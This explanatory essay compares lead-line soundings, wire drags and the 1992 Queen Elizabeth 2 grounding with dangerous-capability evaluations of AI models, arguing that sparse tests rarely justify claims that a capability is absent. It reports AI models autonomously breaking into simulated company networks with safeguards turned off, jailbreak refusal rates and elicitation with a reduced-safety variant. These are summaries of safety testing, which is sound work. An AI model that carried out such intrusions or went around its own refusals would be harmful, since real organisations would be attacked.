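# From lead-line soundings to AI evaluations: what sparse sampling implies for claims that a danger is absent

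## How depths were sounded and how AI models are tested

A sounding is one measurement of water depth at one place. For hundreds of years hydrographers, who survey seas and rivers for navigation, built their charts from soundings they took by hand with a pole or a weighted rope called a lead line. Companies that develop AI models, and the institutes that check those models, now do something similar. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, they give a model a limited number of tasks to find out whether it can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Surveyors and evaluators both get results at separate points, and other people then rely on those results for everything in between.

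### The lead line

*Hydrographic Manual* (Hawley, 1928) set out the method for surveyors of the United States Coast and Geodetic Survey. By then, crews had begun to use echo sounders in deeper water, but in 15 fathoms (90 feet) or less they normally still had to use a lead line or a pole.

The rope had a bronze wire core because ordinary rope stretches and shrinks. The crew soaked it and pulled it tight before attaching the marks. The mark for one fathom was a piece of leather with one strip, for three a blue rag, for five a white cotton rag, for seven a red woollen rag, and for ten a piece of leather with a hole. Threads marked the feet in between. Someone checked the line against a fixed measure at the start and end of each day. A lead weight of at least 8 pounds hung on the end, or 10 to 12 pounds where the water was deeper than 8 fathoms. Most leads have a hollow in the base for wax,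 according to *Hydrography*, a chapter in the 2017 edition of the American navigator's handbook known as Bowditch. Sand or mud sticks to the wax and shows what the bottom is made of, while rock leaves nothing.

Before going out, the hydrographer pencilled parallel lines on a working sheet, and the boat then ran along them at 5 knots or less. The leadsman threw the lead ahead of the boat, far enough for it to reach the bottom just before he passed over the spot. He hauled the rope taut, lifted the lead a little to straighten the rope, let the lead touch again and called out the depth, allowing for any swell. Then he hauled in for the next cast. A crew could repeat this every 15 seconds in less than 2 fathoms, but needed a minute in 10 to 15 fathoms.

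A depth needs a position to be useful on a chart. As the lead line came vertical, two officers with sextants each measured an angle between objects on the shore, one using the left-hand pair and the other the right-hand pair. With a three-armed protractor, they plotted the boat's position from the two angles. On detailed work they aimed for a fix at least every three or four minutes, kept the boat's speed steady, and estimated the positions of the many soundings in between from the times they were taken.

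Surveyors also had to correct for the tide. They read a tide gauge during the work and subtracted the height of the water above a fixed reference level, so a cast of 31 feet, taken with the tide 5 feet above that level, was recorded as 26 feet. Hawley's reference level on the Atlantic coast was the average of the low waters. American charts now use the average of the lower of each day's two low waters, generally over 19 years, according to *Hydrography and Related Information*, a chapter of the American government's manual for chart users. The tide can still fall below an average, so the water is sometimes shallower than charted. Hawley's rounding rules erred on the side of safety. When surveyors worked in whole feet, they rounded a correction of 0.3 feet up to a full foot if it made the recorded depth shallower and down to zero if it made it deeper.

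Cartographers then leave most of the soundings off the chart. Surveyors generally plot their work at a scale at least twice that of the largest chart of the area, so the chart has no room for everything on the survey sheet. Cartographers begin with the shoals and natural channels, keeping the least depth over each shoal and the depth that limits each channel. They then add some deeper soundings to show the shape of the bottom and a few more across the flat areas. This careful selection favours dangerous depths, but a cartographer can only keep a shallow depth that some cast has found.

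Each cast records the depth over only a few inches of bottom. A ten-pound cube of lead would measure about three inches along each side, and sounding leads are longer and thinner than that. On an ordinary open coast with a bottom of sand or mud, Hawley put the lines 200 to 300 metres apart out to a depth of 10 fathoms. A boat at 5 knots that takes a cast every 30 seconds, the usual interval in 4 to 7 fathoms, travels about 77 metres between casts. Even with lines 200 metres apart, each cast represents about 15,000 square metres, roughly two football pitches. Hawley told surveyors not to assume that regular lines would show the least depth in an area. In 1992 the liner Queen Elizabeth 2 ran onto an uncharted rock where the chart relied on soundings from a 1939 survey.

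### A dangerous-capability evaluation

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. The result shows the steps of an evaluation well.

Evaluators start by naming a threat, in this case a model that can attack a well-defended organisation with no human help. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous models, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A capability level like this one, at which a developer is supposed to bring in stronger safeguards,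 is called a threshold.

Evaluators cannot test a model on real power stations and hospitals to see whether it meets that description, so they choose tasks to stand for the threat. With advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI developed a series of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Zero Energy is the hardest so far. In April 2026 AISI had reported on an easier range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

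The model then attempts the task under conditions the evaluators set. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them no human help. The range had no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Both made the attack easier than it would be against a real company with the same controls and a security team on duty.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to perform at its best, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It can also involve choosing a different version of the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a variant with reduced safety training for one test of covert influence operations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Such a variant is less likely to refuse, so its score is a better guide to its skill.

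GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. These runs all tested one network, and 23 successes are the evidence that models can break into it.

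That score was all or nothing, but evaluators can also score attempts in other ways. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Someone could report from those ten attempts that the model solves the range, that it solves it 30% of the time, or that it gets about two-thirds of the way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by an AI security company, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a set of longer scenarios. Counting challenges solved at least once is more natural when the question is whether a model can do something at all, though the count depends on how many tries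 the model gets.

Finally, the evaluators or the developer compare the scores with the threshold. This takes judgement, because the threshold is a paragraph of prose and the score is a number from a particular set of tasks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said early results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls to match, without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level.

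### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Anthropic distinguishes the two in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists, among the limitations of its analysis, that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

Results for a single model can look very different depending on whether someone measures its propensity or its capability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to get a model to give help that its rules forbid. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. By this measure of propensity, the newer model is safer. But with its safeguards off, the newer model got into Zero Energy in every run it completed, and the older one never did. Anyone who gets around the newer model's refusals therefore has a more capable attacker than the older model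 would provide.

The subject here is capability. Propensity matters only where it interferes with measuring capability, for instance when a model declines a task it could have done.

### What lies between the points

Successes are fairly easy to interpret. A cast that touches rock at 20 feet shows that there is rock at 20 feet, and a model that breaks into a network can break into that network, at least under the conditions of the test. Null results, where a test or survey looked for a danger and did not find it, are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are null results, and Irregular's evaluation includes another. On a set of challenges that use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" class and 39% of the "Hard" class, but neither it nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any in the top class, "Elite". Strictly, this shows only that the two models failed the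 Elite challenges Irregular wrote, with the tools and number of attempts it allowed.

A claim of absence goes further, because it means that the hazard or capability is not there, not just that it has not been found. Developers have a reason to make such claims, since their thresholds describe broad abilities and they need to decide whether a model meets them. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. When it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. To reach CB-2, a model would have to functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

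In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Its argument in the system card rested partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it across the tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic worded its finding on hacking more carefully in the same card, writing that it saw "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. That wording reports a null result, whereas the CB-2 statement is close to a claim of absence, which is the kind of statement a decision about safeguards is more likely to rest on.

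Evaluators acknowledge that these judgements are uncertain. Anthropic did so for its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said that it was uncertain. A general hedge like this is honest, but it applies equally to the whole verdict, so readers cannot tell which areas the evaluators tested thoroughly and which they barely tested.

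A navigator who sees 41 feet and 43 feet side by side on a chart will steer between them and expect about 42. Someone who concludes that a model lacks an ability because it failed every task in a set meant to test for it is making the same kind of inference. Neither has a measurement of the case they are relying on, so both inferences need some justification besides the measurements themselves.

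## Why a survey can miss a rock between its soundings

A survey vessel takes soundings along parallel lines, and the distance between neighbouring lines, called the line spacing, largely determines which rocks the survey will miss. The vessel measures only a narrow strip of seabed under each line, so a rock that fits between two strips goes unrecorded, however carefully the crew measures.

### The chance of crossing a rock

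Stenborg (1983), in *Sea Surveying*, worked out how likely a survey is to find such a rock. Stenborg, who worked for the Swedish hydrographic department, wanted to help surveyors choose their line spacing, which affects the cost of a survey more than any other factor.

Suppose the lines are *s* metres apart, and each sounding covers a patch of bottom *b* metres wide, known as its footprint. A round rock *d* metres wide lies somewhere in the area, and the surveyors, who know nothing about it, have not placed their lines with it in mind. A strip touches the rock if the rock's centre is within half of *b* plus half of *d* of the line, on either side. This makes a band *d* + *b* metres wide around each line, and there is one such band in every *s* metres. The chance that a line passes over the rock is therefore:

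(*d* + *b*) / *s*

If *d* + *b* is as large as *s*, the surveyors will cross every rock of that size. The result is a detection probability, the chance that a procedure finds the danger if it is there.

The figures for the Queen Elizabeth 2 come from the *Report of the Investigation into the Grounding of Passenger Vessel Queen Elizabeth* by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. In 1939 the Coast and Geodetic Survey ran lines 400 metres apart over the place where the liner later grounded. Its echo sounder sent down a cone of sound with a footprint about 0.4 times as wide as the water was deep, or 4.8 metres in 12 metres of water. One of the rocks the ship hit was about 12 feet (3.7 metres) across. The footprint and the rock have a combined width of 8.5 metres, so survey lines placed at random 400 metres apart would have had about a 2% chance (8.5/400) of the footprint touching the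 rock.

The table repeats the calculation for more closely spaced lines, with the same rock and footprint. The last column gives the length of line a boat must run to survey each square kilometre.

| Line spacing | Chance of crossing the rock | Line per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m (the 1939 survey) | 2.1% | 2.5 km |
| 125 m | 6.8% | 8 km |
| 62.5 m | 13.6% | 16 km |
| 10 m (the 1992 resurvey) | 85% | 100 km |

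When MAIB reported in 1993, British surveyors would have run lines 125 metres apart in an area like this, or 62.5 metres apart where the water was less than 40 metres deep. Even then, they would have missed this rock about six times out of seven with the echo sounder alone. British practice also required a sonar search between the lines. Closing the gaps with soundings is slow. At 5 knots, a boat takes 16 minutes to run 2.5 kilometres of line and nearly 11 hours to run 100 kilometres.

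The chance also depends on the size of the hazard. With lines 400 metres apart, the 1939 surveyors could not have missed a shoal 400 metres wide, but they had only about a 51% chance of crossing one 200 metres wide and very little chance of crossing a boulder. An estimate of how likely a survey is to find a hazard therefore makes little sense unless it states the hazard's size.

### What the formula leaves out

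Stenborg assumed that the boat went slowly enough to cover all, or nearly all, of the bottom along each line, but the 1939 crew may not have managed this. Perugini (2009), in *Grounding of the Queen Elizabeth 2 (response)*, explained that an operator watched a light flash on a dial and wrote down the depth at regular intervals, because the echo sounder did not draw a continuous trace. If the written soundings were 50 metres apart, say, each would represent 20,000 square metres. A sounding would detect the rock only if the rock's centre lay within a circle 8.5 metres across, an area of 57 square metres, so the chance of detecting it would be about 0.3%. An alert operator might also notice a shallow flash between the regular readings, so the real chance was probably between 0.3% and 2%.

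Stenborg also counted a rock as found if the edge of the beam touched it, but warned that an echo from the edge can go unnoticed, even when it comes from something shallower than the recorded depth. A narrower beam reduces this problem but covers less of the bottom. If the beam's width is negligible, lines 10 metres apart have a 37% chance of crossing a rock 3.7 metres wide, rather than 85%.

When lines are 400 metres apart, straying off the line barely changes the average chance of finding the rock, because the boat measures a different strip instead. When lines are close together, a boat that strays covers some of the bottom twice and leaves a gap elsewhere. By Stenborg's formula for this case, straying 3 metres from one of a set of lines 10 metres apart lowers the chance of finding the rock from 85% to about 78%.

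Surveyors sometimes run a second set of lines across the first. If each set has a chance *m* of finding the rock, the chance that at least one of them finds it is *m*(2 − *m*), whatever angle they cross at. For the 1939 spacing, the second set raises the chance from 2.1% to 4.2%, about the same as halving the spacing would.

Under the formula, a rock also counts as found if a line touches it, but a mariner needs to know its least depth. A line across the side of a boulder records a greater depth than the top's, so the surveyors may know that something is there without knowing that it is shallow enough to hit.

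### The Queen Elizabeth 2

On the evening of 7 August 1992, the liner left Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, for New York with 1,824 passengers and 1,003 crew. It was running about 50 minutes late. In still water, its bow reached 32 feet 4 inches below the surface. Once the ship was clear of local traffic, the master, with the local pilot's agreement, increased speed to about 24 or 25 knots.

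At 21:44 the ship passed a buoy where the channel widens, and the pilot turned right. This was the pilot's usual way out, but it was not the course the ship's navigator had drawn, and the pilot had not discussed it with the officers. The second officer plotted the new heading and saw that it led towards a shoal some miles ahead. The master asked to pass further south, and the pilot turned back to the left. The new track ran close to a charted depth of 39 feet, south of Cuttyhunk Island.

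Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed how close the track came to the 39-foot sounding. MAIB found that neither the master, the pilot nor the second officer had. The Nautical Institute's *93066 Grounding of the QE2* (1993), which compares the British and American reports, gives the American version, in which the second officer saw the sounding, compared it with the ship's draught and said nothing. The navigator had earlier hatched this area in pencil as a warning, but only on one of the two British charts, and by this time the second officer had switched to the other.

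At 21:58 the ship shook heavily twice, about 12 seconds apart. The officers first suspected a mechanical failure, but the ship had run over two rocks, and several tanks in the bottom of the hull were open to the sea. Nobody was hurt.

The resurvey began three days later. Perugini commanded the survey ship Rude for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had taken over the Coast and Geodetic Survey's work. The crew ran sonar lines, then more closely spaced ones, and sent down divers, who found a boulder about 12 feet across. Its flat top was bare of marine growth and had traces of red material on it. About 150 metres further along the grounded ship's track, they found a second rock, which seemed to be fractured and had steel filings and paint chips on it. Laboratory analysis matched samples from both rocks to the ship's hull. After correction for the tide, the least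 depths were 34.2 feet over the first rock and 33.4 feet over the second. About 300 metres east of the first rock, the crew found a place only 31.5 feet deep, which the grounded ship had not touched.

They also measured the spot where the chart showed 39 feet and found it was 39 feet deep. Rocks shallow enough to hole the ship lay within 200 metres of that spot, between two of the 1939 sounding lines.

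Every sounding near the accident could have been right while the chart gave a false picture of the bottom. Sounding the same spots again would only have confirmed the charted depths, so finding the error required measuring somewhere new. Rerunning the same tasks in a test of an AI model has the same limit, because it can't reveal a danger that appears only on other tasks.

The recorded depths also became shallower as surveyors searched more closely. In 1887 a crew using lead lines recorded depths greater than 39 feet in the area. In 1939 a crew with an echo sounder found the 39-foot spot, and in 1992 the Rude's crew found 31.5 feet. Glaciers had left these boulders long before, so the recorded depths very probably changed because of the closer searching, not because the seabed changed.

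Ships had sailed these waters for three centuries, but their safe passages showed little about rocks 34 feet down, because the Queen Elizabeth 2 was the deepest vessel to have gone through Vineyard Sound. The ship was about 32 metres wide, so on a random track parallel to the survey lines, its hull would have had roughly a 9% chance of passing over the first rock in a 400-metre strip. That was four times the chance the surveyors had with their echo sounder.

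### What one rock suggests about the others

When a search is unlikely to find any particular rock, finding one suggests that there are many more. If 50 boulders like the first one were scattered over an area, lines 400 metres apart would cross about one of them on average, because the chance of crossing each is 0.021. Surveyors who cross one might therefore guess that there are about 50.

This estimate works only if the surveyors placed their lines without knowing where the rocks were. A crew that steers towards a shoal that local fishermen have described has much more than a 2% chance of finding it. The estimate also covers only rocks of about the same size as the one found, since larger ones are easier to find. And a single find is very weak evidence, compatible by the usual 95% standard with anything from one rock to about 260.

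Scaling up from a sparse sample can mislead anyone who looks only at the surveys that found something. Suppose 50 bays contain one boulder each, and surveyors sample 2% of every bay. They would find a boulder in about one bay and, dividing one by 2%, estimate that this bay contains 50 boulders. Fifty is the right total for all the bays together but far too high for that bay.

Knowing the seabed helps people decide how seriously to take the estimate. A boulder found on a sandy plain may be the only one there. Off Cuttyhunk, though, Perugini described stretches of flat bottom littered with boulders, some rising 20 feet from a base only 20 feet wide. A crew using a narrow-beam echo sounder in 40 feet of water could easily miss one even with lines 10 metres apart. In 1939 the surveyors had crossed a point more than 10 feet shallower than the soundings on either side, on a bottom that the chart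 marked as rock, and that was a good reason to expect more.

*The rocky horror show that left the Queen in a scrape* (Cathcart, 1993) reports that investigators found at least 16 rocks in the area. If all 16 had been the size of the first and independently scattered, the 1939 lines would have had only about a 29% chance of crossing any of them. Perugini worked in these boulder fields for more than four years and was often amazed that the 1939 crews had found some isolated boulders and charted them accurately. But the Rude's crew also found dozens of features that earlier surveyors had missed. We would expect both results from a search that finds a small share of what is there.

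Local people sometimes know about hazards that are missing from the chart. The commander of a later survey of Vineyard Sound told the Vineyard Gazette that local people already knew about the uncharted wrecks the crew had found. Such knowledge is little help to a visiting ship that relies on the chart. In *On Risk-Based Expression of Hydrographic Uncertainty*, Calder (2015) proposed a way to estimate a ship's risk that accounts for both what surveyors have measured in an area and how much is still unknown.

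### Who was to blame

Nobody disputes that the 1939 survey missed the rocks, but people disagree about whether the surveyors should have gone back to look for them and whether the ship should have been there at all.

Captain Lusk faulted the surveyors in Hydro International's *Grounding of the Queen Elizabeth 2* (2009). The 39-foot sounding lay on one of the main lines, between depths of 52 feet to the south and 50 feet to the north. The crew had added it between their regular soundings, which Lusk took as a sign that they knew it mattered. The Coast and Geodetic Survey's 1931 manual told hydrographers to circle any sign of a shoal in red pencil and examine it thoroughly, "regardless of any prearranged system of lines". The crew should have run closely spaced lines across the shoal and then felt for its highest points with a lead, but they did neither, and nobody surveyed it again for 53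 years. Lusk argued that the pilot would have avoided the area if the chart had shown the shoal's true depth, which Lusk put at 30 feet, slightly less than the resurvey's 31.5.

Perugini, replying for NOAA, said that the manual gave the 1939 crew discretion over which soundings to follow up. Perugini was reluctant to second-guess people working with primitive equipment, but admitted that a surveyor in 1992 would have liked to think he would have investigated further. More damagingly for NOAA, Perugini reported that the office staff who reviewed the survey had noted that the 39-foot sounding needed more work, but neither the Coast and Geodetic Survey nor NOAA ever assigned it.

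Perugini's stronger argument was about how the ship was navigated. The navigator had marked the 39-foot area for caution, and neither the pilot's original route nor the navigator's would have crossed the rocks. The ship crossed them only because the two had never agreed on a route. It had also come close to grounding about 6 miles earlier, near the buoy, where Coast Guard investigators thought there might have been less than a foot of water under the hull. A parallel track half a mile to the east would have given it 60 to 90 feet of water through most of the Sound.

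The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took much the same view. It found that the probable cause was that the pilot, master and watchkeepers failed to agree on a plan and keep track of the situation after the unplanned turn. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1993) to NOAA, the board said the charts had been good enough to plan a course around the 39-foot sounding. It still thought mariners needed to know more about the surveys behind the charts, and asked NOAA to publish the surveys' dates, methods and line spacing. MAIB gave the chart more of the blame. It listed the uncharted shallow depths as an immediate cause, along with the master's errors over the tide and the ship's squat, and criticised the ship's speed and planning.

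Squat is the sinking of a moving hull towards the bottom as the water level around it falls. It increases with speed and in shallow water. The estimates of squat that night bear on whether the ship would have grounded even if the chart had been right. The tide was 0.8 feet above the chart's reference level, so a bottom 39 feet deep on the chart would have left about 7.4 feet of water under the bow before any squat.

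The master had expected squat of 1 to 1.5 feet. MAIB calculated that it was at least 2.7 feet, because the bow had to sink that far to touch the first rock, and thought the true figure was around 3.2 feet. Cathcart reported that Cunard, the ship's owner, estimated 2 to 3.5 feet. With any of these figures, the ship would have cleared a 39-foot bottom by almost 4 feet or more. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1993), a letter to Cunard, put squat at probably 4.5 to 8 feet. According to Cathcart, the American authorities believed the ship would probably have hit bottom even without the uncharted rocks. But at a depth of 39 feet, only squat near the top of the NTSB's range would have been enough. The experts also disagreed about how the hull was tilted, with American computer simulations putting the bow lower and British model tests putting the stern lower.

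Cunard sued the United States, alleging that NOAA and its predecessor had been negligent in not following up the 39-foot sounding. American law allowed some such claims. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that the government's protection for discretionary decisions did not bar oil tanker owners from suing over the work of NOAA hydrographers, as Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Glacier Bay* (1995) records. In Cunard's case, NOAA argued that it could choose which soundings to investigate, that this one lay outside the normal shipping lanes, and that ships as large as the Queen Elizabeth 2 never used these waters in 1939. After a trial in 1997 the judge dismissed the complaint.

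Lusk's argument about the survey is stronger. The manual told surveyors to investigate signs such as a spot 11 feet shallower than its neighbours on a rocky bottom, and reviewers at NOAA's predecessor had asked for a closer look at this one. The evidence favours Perugini and the NTSB on the ship's conduct, because the officers had enough information to stay away. But the officers did not have the reviewers' note, and the chart showed the 39-foot figure without the date of the survey, the distance between its lines or any sign of the reviewers' request.

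## How a full-area search supports a claim of absence

The Coast and Geodetic Survey had been using the wire drag, which finds rocks between sounding lines, for 35 years when it sounded the waters off Cuttyhunk Island in 1939. The drag is a long steel wire that two boats tow at a set depth, and it catches on anything that rises above that depth. If the boats cross an area without a catch, the surveyors know that nothing there stands higher than the wire. They learn almost nothing else about the bottom, which could be one foot or a hundred feet below the wire.

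Unlike sounding, which samples an area, dragging is a search because the wire passes through every place in its path. In a full-area search, surveyors examine the whole bottom for objects above a stated size, or clear the whole area to a stated depth.

In principle, surveyors could search a whole area with a lead line by taking enough soundings. To be certain of touching a rock with a top one metre wide, a crew would have to make casts on a square grid about 70 centimetres apart, or 2 million casts per square kilometre. At one cast every 30 seconds, that would take nearly two years without a break. Hawley (1919) reported in *Construction and Operation of the Wire Drag* that a drag party in deep water often covered 10 square miles in a day.

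### How the drag worked

The wire was an eighth of an inch thick. Weights held it down every 300 to 600 feet, and each weight hung by a cable from a buoy. The crew could change the wire's depth by winding the cable in or out at the buoy. A launch at each end headed slightly outwards to keep the wire taut, and the drag moved at about 1.5 miles per hour. Because the wire trailed in a curve, a drag 5,000 feet long cleared a strip about 4,500 feet wide.

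When the wire hit a rock, the launches lost speed and swung inwards, and the buoys lined up pointing at the obstruction. The crew of a smaller boat went to the spot, felt for the top of the rock with a lead line and freed the wire. The party later dragged the spot again with the wire 2 or 3 feet above the least depth they had found. The wire catches if the top of the rock is above it and passes clean if the top is below, so a catch at one known depth and a clean pass at another place the top between them.

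Heck (1931), who had led some of the early drag parties, described a rocky pinnacle that showed why repeated dragging mattered. The chart gave its depth as 11 fathoms, or 66 feet. Four times, the party set the drag to pass over the least depth found so far, and each time it grounded on the rock again. The final depth was 11 feet. After each grounding, the crew had sounded more carefully than in the best ordinary surveys, guided by the drag's buoys, and had still missed the top.

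Heck also tried a lead line on a coral reef off Puerto Rico, in about 12 feet of water so clear that the bottom was visible. The lead, hanging at 11 feet, swung within 6 inches of a coral projection 5 feet high and did not touch it. A surveyor who relied on that cast would have recorded at least 11 feet of water beside coral that rose to about 7 feet below the surface.

### What makes a clean pass trustworthy

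A null result, in which the wire catches nothing, is good evidence of absence only if the wire was where the surveyors thought it was. To calculate the depth they had cleared, they took the length of the cables and subtracted the lift, which is how far the wire rose as the boats pulled it, and the height of the tide above the chart's reference level. With 45 feet of cable, 2 feet of lift and a 4-foot tide, they had cleared the area to 39 feet.

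Lift was usually no more than 2 feet, but it varied with speed and current, so the crew measured it. A boat waited ahead of the drag and lowered a metal rod into the wire's path. *Methods of Sweeping Used in Various Countries* describes a later version of the test, in which the crew coated the rod with white lead and grease. The wire scraped a mark in the coating, which showed the wire's depth to within half a foot. The crew tested every section when they started dragging and again whenever they changed the depth.

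Hawley's rules required the surveyors to claim less when they were unsure. If one end of a section hung deeper than the other, they recorded the shallower depth for the whole section. In deep water they could allow an extra foot or two for lift. If the boats lost tension, the floats along the wire would raise it, so the surveyors ended the line there and did not count the water beyond.

Hawley also required neighbouring strips to overlap. Small gaps, called splits, still appeared when a crew lost control of the drag or had to stop for a shoal. The party plotted its strips on a sheet, outlined each patch in a colour that showed how deep it had been cleared, and went back at the end to fill the splits.

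This record of where the wire had been was as important as its depth. At Key West, Heck tried to find a straight channel through a reef where coral heads stood 16 to 20 feet above a flat bottom, in many places as close together as trees in a forest. One hazy day the party came through with a 500-foot drag and caught nothing. But the haze had kept them from fixing their position as they reached the reef, so they didn't know which water the drag had cleared. They tried to repeat the run and could not. Heck thought the wire must have missed at least six large coral heads by inches.

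In Heck's first season in Eggemoggin Reach, Maine, the party set out to prove the deep water clear and carefully avoided all the known shoals. They worked so fast that Heck telegraphed the office for another plotting sheet before the season was half over. Six years later, Heck's colleagues went over the same region, examined the shoals, and found a considerable number of important dangers. The first season's work may well have been correct for the water the wire passed through, but the party had left out the places that were most likely to contain rocks and slowest to drag. The number of square miles cleared was therefore a poor measure of how much danger they had ruled out.

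Finally, surveyors need to know what the wire will catch on. Rock stops it instantly, but Hawley warned that it can slide through mud, sand or gravel. To find a sandbank, the crew had to put the buoys closer together and watch for any that tipped over. A clean pass with an ordinary drag is therefore much stronger evidence that an area has no rocks than that it has no sandbanks.

A wire dragged at 35 feet will catch any rock in the searched area that is shallow enough to hit a ship that draws 30 feet, whatever the rock's shape, because such a rock must extend up through the 35-foot level. A test of an AI model would support a claim of absence as strongly only if it tested a step that every route to the harm requires.

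### What the drag found

The best-known figure for the drag's success comes from *Notes on Wire-Drag Surveys* (Edgell, 1932), written for the British Admiralty, which reports that American surveyors found 3,500 new shoals in one area of 4,000 square miles. The figure seems to come from Hawley, who gave it as the total for work on several coasts, including those of New England, Alaska, Florida and Puerto Rico. It amounts to nearly one previously unknown obstruction per square mile, though not all of them endangered ships. Surveyors chose many of these places because they expected hazards there, so the rate is a poor guide to an ordinary stretch of sandy coast.

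A comparison on the Pacific coast is more informative, because the drag parties there searched areas where other crews had already made good modern surveys. *Wire Drag Surveys, Pacific Coast, 1934-1937* (Rittenburg, 1937) reports that the drag parties found 275 shoals in these areas between 1934 and 1937. The earlier soundings had given little or no sign of at least three-quarters of them. Following up suspicious soundings, as surveyors should have done off Cuttyhunk, would therefore not have led anyone to most of these shoals.

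Surveyors had recently repeated the soundings near Cape Blanco, Oregon, but the drag still found 56 unknown rocks there. One was a small pinnacle under 16.5 feet of water, about 50 feet off the end of a lumber company's dock. Ships drawing 20 feet or more had manoeuvred in the area for several years without hitting it. The company blasted it away immediately after the discovery.

Rittenburg thought that ordinary surveys would have missed most of the rocks in another area, off Cape Mendocino in California, "regardless of the spacing of lines used". This is too strong if taken literally, since lines close enough together would cross any rock. It is easier to accept as a practical judgement about pinnacles that rise steeply from deep water, especially after Heck's experience of sounding around a rock whose position was already known. The parties left out the sandy beaches of Monterey Bay, where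 they considered dragging unnecessary.

Dragging was slow to set up and expensive, costing roughly $75 to $100 per square mile in average conditions and as much as $1,000 in small areas with difficult currents. The cost also rose with the number of shoals, because the crew had to stop and examine each one.

### Searching with sonar

Before side-scan sonar, the drag was the only way to find objects between sounding lines, according to NOAA. A side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound out to both sides and builds an image of the bottom from the echoes. An object that rises from the bottom blocks some of the sound and leaves a shadow, and surveyors use the shadow's length to calculate the object's height. If the sonar is 10 metres above a flat bottom and a 5-metre shadow ends 50 metres away, the object is about 1 metre high (5 × 10/50). A multibeam echo sounder sends out a fan of narrow beams and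 measures the depth at many points across a wide strip at once.

The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) publishes the international rules for such surveys in its *Standards for Hydrographic Surveys* (S-44, edition 6.2.0, 2024). S-44 divides surveys into five orders and sets separate minimum requirements for finding objects and for measuring depth.

| Order | Objects the system must be able to detect | Area searched for objects | Area covered by depth measurement |
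|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1b | Not specified | Recommended, not required | 5% |
| 1a | Cubes over 2 m; in water deeper than 40 m, over 10% of the depth | 100% | Up to 100% |
| Special | Cubes over 1 m | 100% | 100% |
| Exclusive | Cubes over 0.5 m | 200% | 200% |

Order 1a, which is meant for waters such as harbours and coastal channels, shows why the two kinds of coverage are separate. Surveyors can search the whole area with side-scan sonar that does not measure depth, as long as they use another instrument to find the least depth over every significant object.

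Both kinds of coverage differ from the density of soundings. A crew could take 10,000 soundings in a square kilometre by measuring every 10 centimetres along a single line or every 10 metres on a grid. The average density is the same, but the single line leaves nearly the whole area unexamined.

An Order 1b survey is still a sample, and the IHO recommends it only where ships have plenty of water beneath them. The 5% requirement is based on an echo sounder with a narrow beam and lines spaced at about three times the water depth. In 12 metres of water, lines that far apart would have about a 15% chance of crossing a boulder like the one the Queen Elizabeth 2 hit.

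Even a 100% search can miss things. The IHO states that no single system is guaranteed to detect every object, and that some objects smaller than the cubes in its standard are dangerous. It tells hydrographic offices to judge the whole survey system, including procedures and people, when deciding what size of object a survey can detect. An earlier edition of the standard left national authorities to design the targets surveyors use to show that their equipment can find an object of a known size.

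Searching an area twice, as the Exclusive Order requires, helps most when the two searches fail for different reasons. If each misses 10% of objects, and the misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if a certain kind of object returns an echo too weak for the sonar to detect, a second search with the same sonar will probably miss it too. The IHO therefore suggests using a different kind of system when surveyors suspect a hazard that theirs cannot detect.

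### The form of a supportable claim

Surveyors can support a claim of absence if they state it as having found nothing larger than X in area Y, using method Z, on date T. The IHO requires every survey to come with, among other things, the size of object the system could detect, the share of the area searched, the technique and the dates.

A wire drag can support a claim that nothing in the searched area is shallower than a given depth. In 1937 Rittenburg's party dragged a channel at least a mile wide inside Blunt's Reef, off Cape Mendocino, and found nothing shallower than 35 feet. Wrecks had once been so frequent there that insurers refused to cover ships using the passage. Rittenburg concluded that, with buoys in the right places, the channel would be safe for vessels drawing up to 24 feet, which left 11 feet to spare on a coast known for heavy swells.

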